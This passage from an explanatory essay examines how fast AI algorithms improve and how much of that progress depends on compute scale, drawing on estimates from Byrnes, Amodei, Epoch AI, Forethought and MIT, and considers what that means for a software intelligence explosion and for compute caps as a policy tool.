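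On these figures, all software improvements together halved the cost about every 13 months, while learning algorithms alone halved it about every three years. The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, but it shows that the overall trend can be fast even when the algorithms themselves improve slowly.

The leading companies may have made faster gains than a small open-source project shows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and engineering were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes objects that this rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain in seven years, which he finds incredible. Epoch AI has a similar worry about its own best guess of tenfold a year. At that rate, software would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are fairly similar.

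Epoch AI thinks better data explain much of this. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected and artificially generated text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Capabilities also improved in a year when training compute grew little, and scale-dependent algorithms alone would not explain that improvement. If data are the main cause, software progress might continue through a hardware slowdown, but nobody has measured how much the benefit of better data depends on scale.

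### What scale dependence implies for fixed hardware

Forethought uses the earlier MIT figures to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved without more compute. As compute grew, efficiency increased 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, efficiency would have increased 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so progress after that switch would have been far slower.

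Scale dependence suggests that software will improve less when hardware stalls, but Forethought describes how it could also make a software intelligence explosion more likely. Larger computers may make new kinds of algorithms useful. If hardware stopped growing only after training runs had reached $10^{32}$ FLOP, researchers might find many improvements that would not have helped at $10^{27}$. Past progress at smaller scales would then be a poor guide to future progress.

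This second argument is a reason for more uncertainty, but little reason to expect faster progress. The new algorithms might be much better than past ones, or there might be hardly any new ones. The slower historical rate at constant compute is still the only measured starting point, even if it is a weak one.

Scale dependence also changes how to read estimates of the returns to research. Epoch AI explains that raising the assumed rate of software progress from 3x to 10x a year makes research effort look several times more productive, and an explosion more likely. But if much of the progress came from using larger computers, those calculations overstate how productive the research was. Epoch AI's essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible.

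Most of this evidence concerns text prediction. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may depend on scale even more, because a model that never finds a correct answer receives no reward. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence. Other improvements may help less at larger scales. One study suggests that filtering out poor training data improves performance when compute is scarce but harms it when compute is abundant.

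The same uncertainty affects proposals to control AI by limiting compute. *The Closing Window* warns that algorithmic progress would force governments to keep lowering a cap on training runs, until dangerous models might need only a single consumer chip. If most gains require scale, a fixed cap would remain effective for longer. Restricting algorithmic research while compute grows would work less well, because larger computers make good algorithms easier to recognise. Forethought notes that even a badly built Transformer would now outperform an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly fail to notice.
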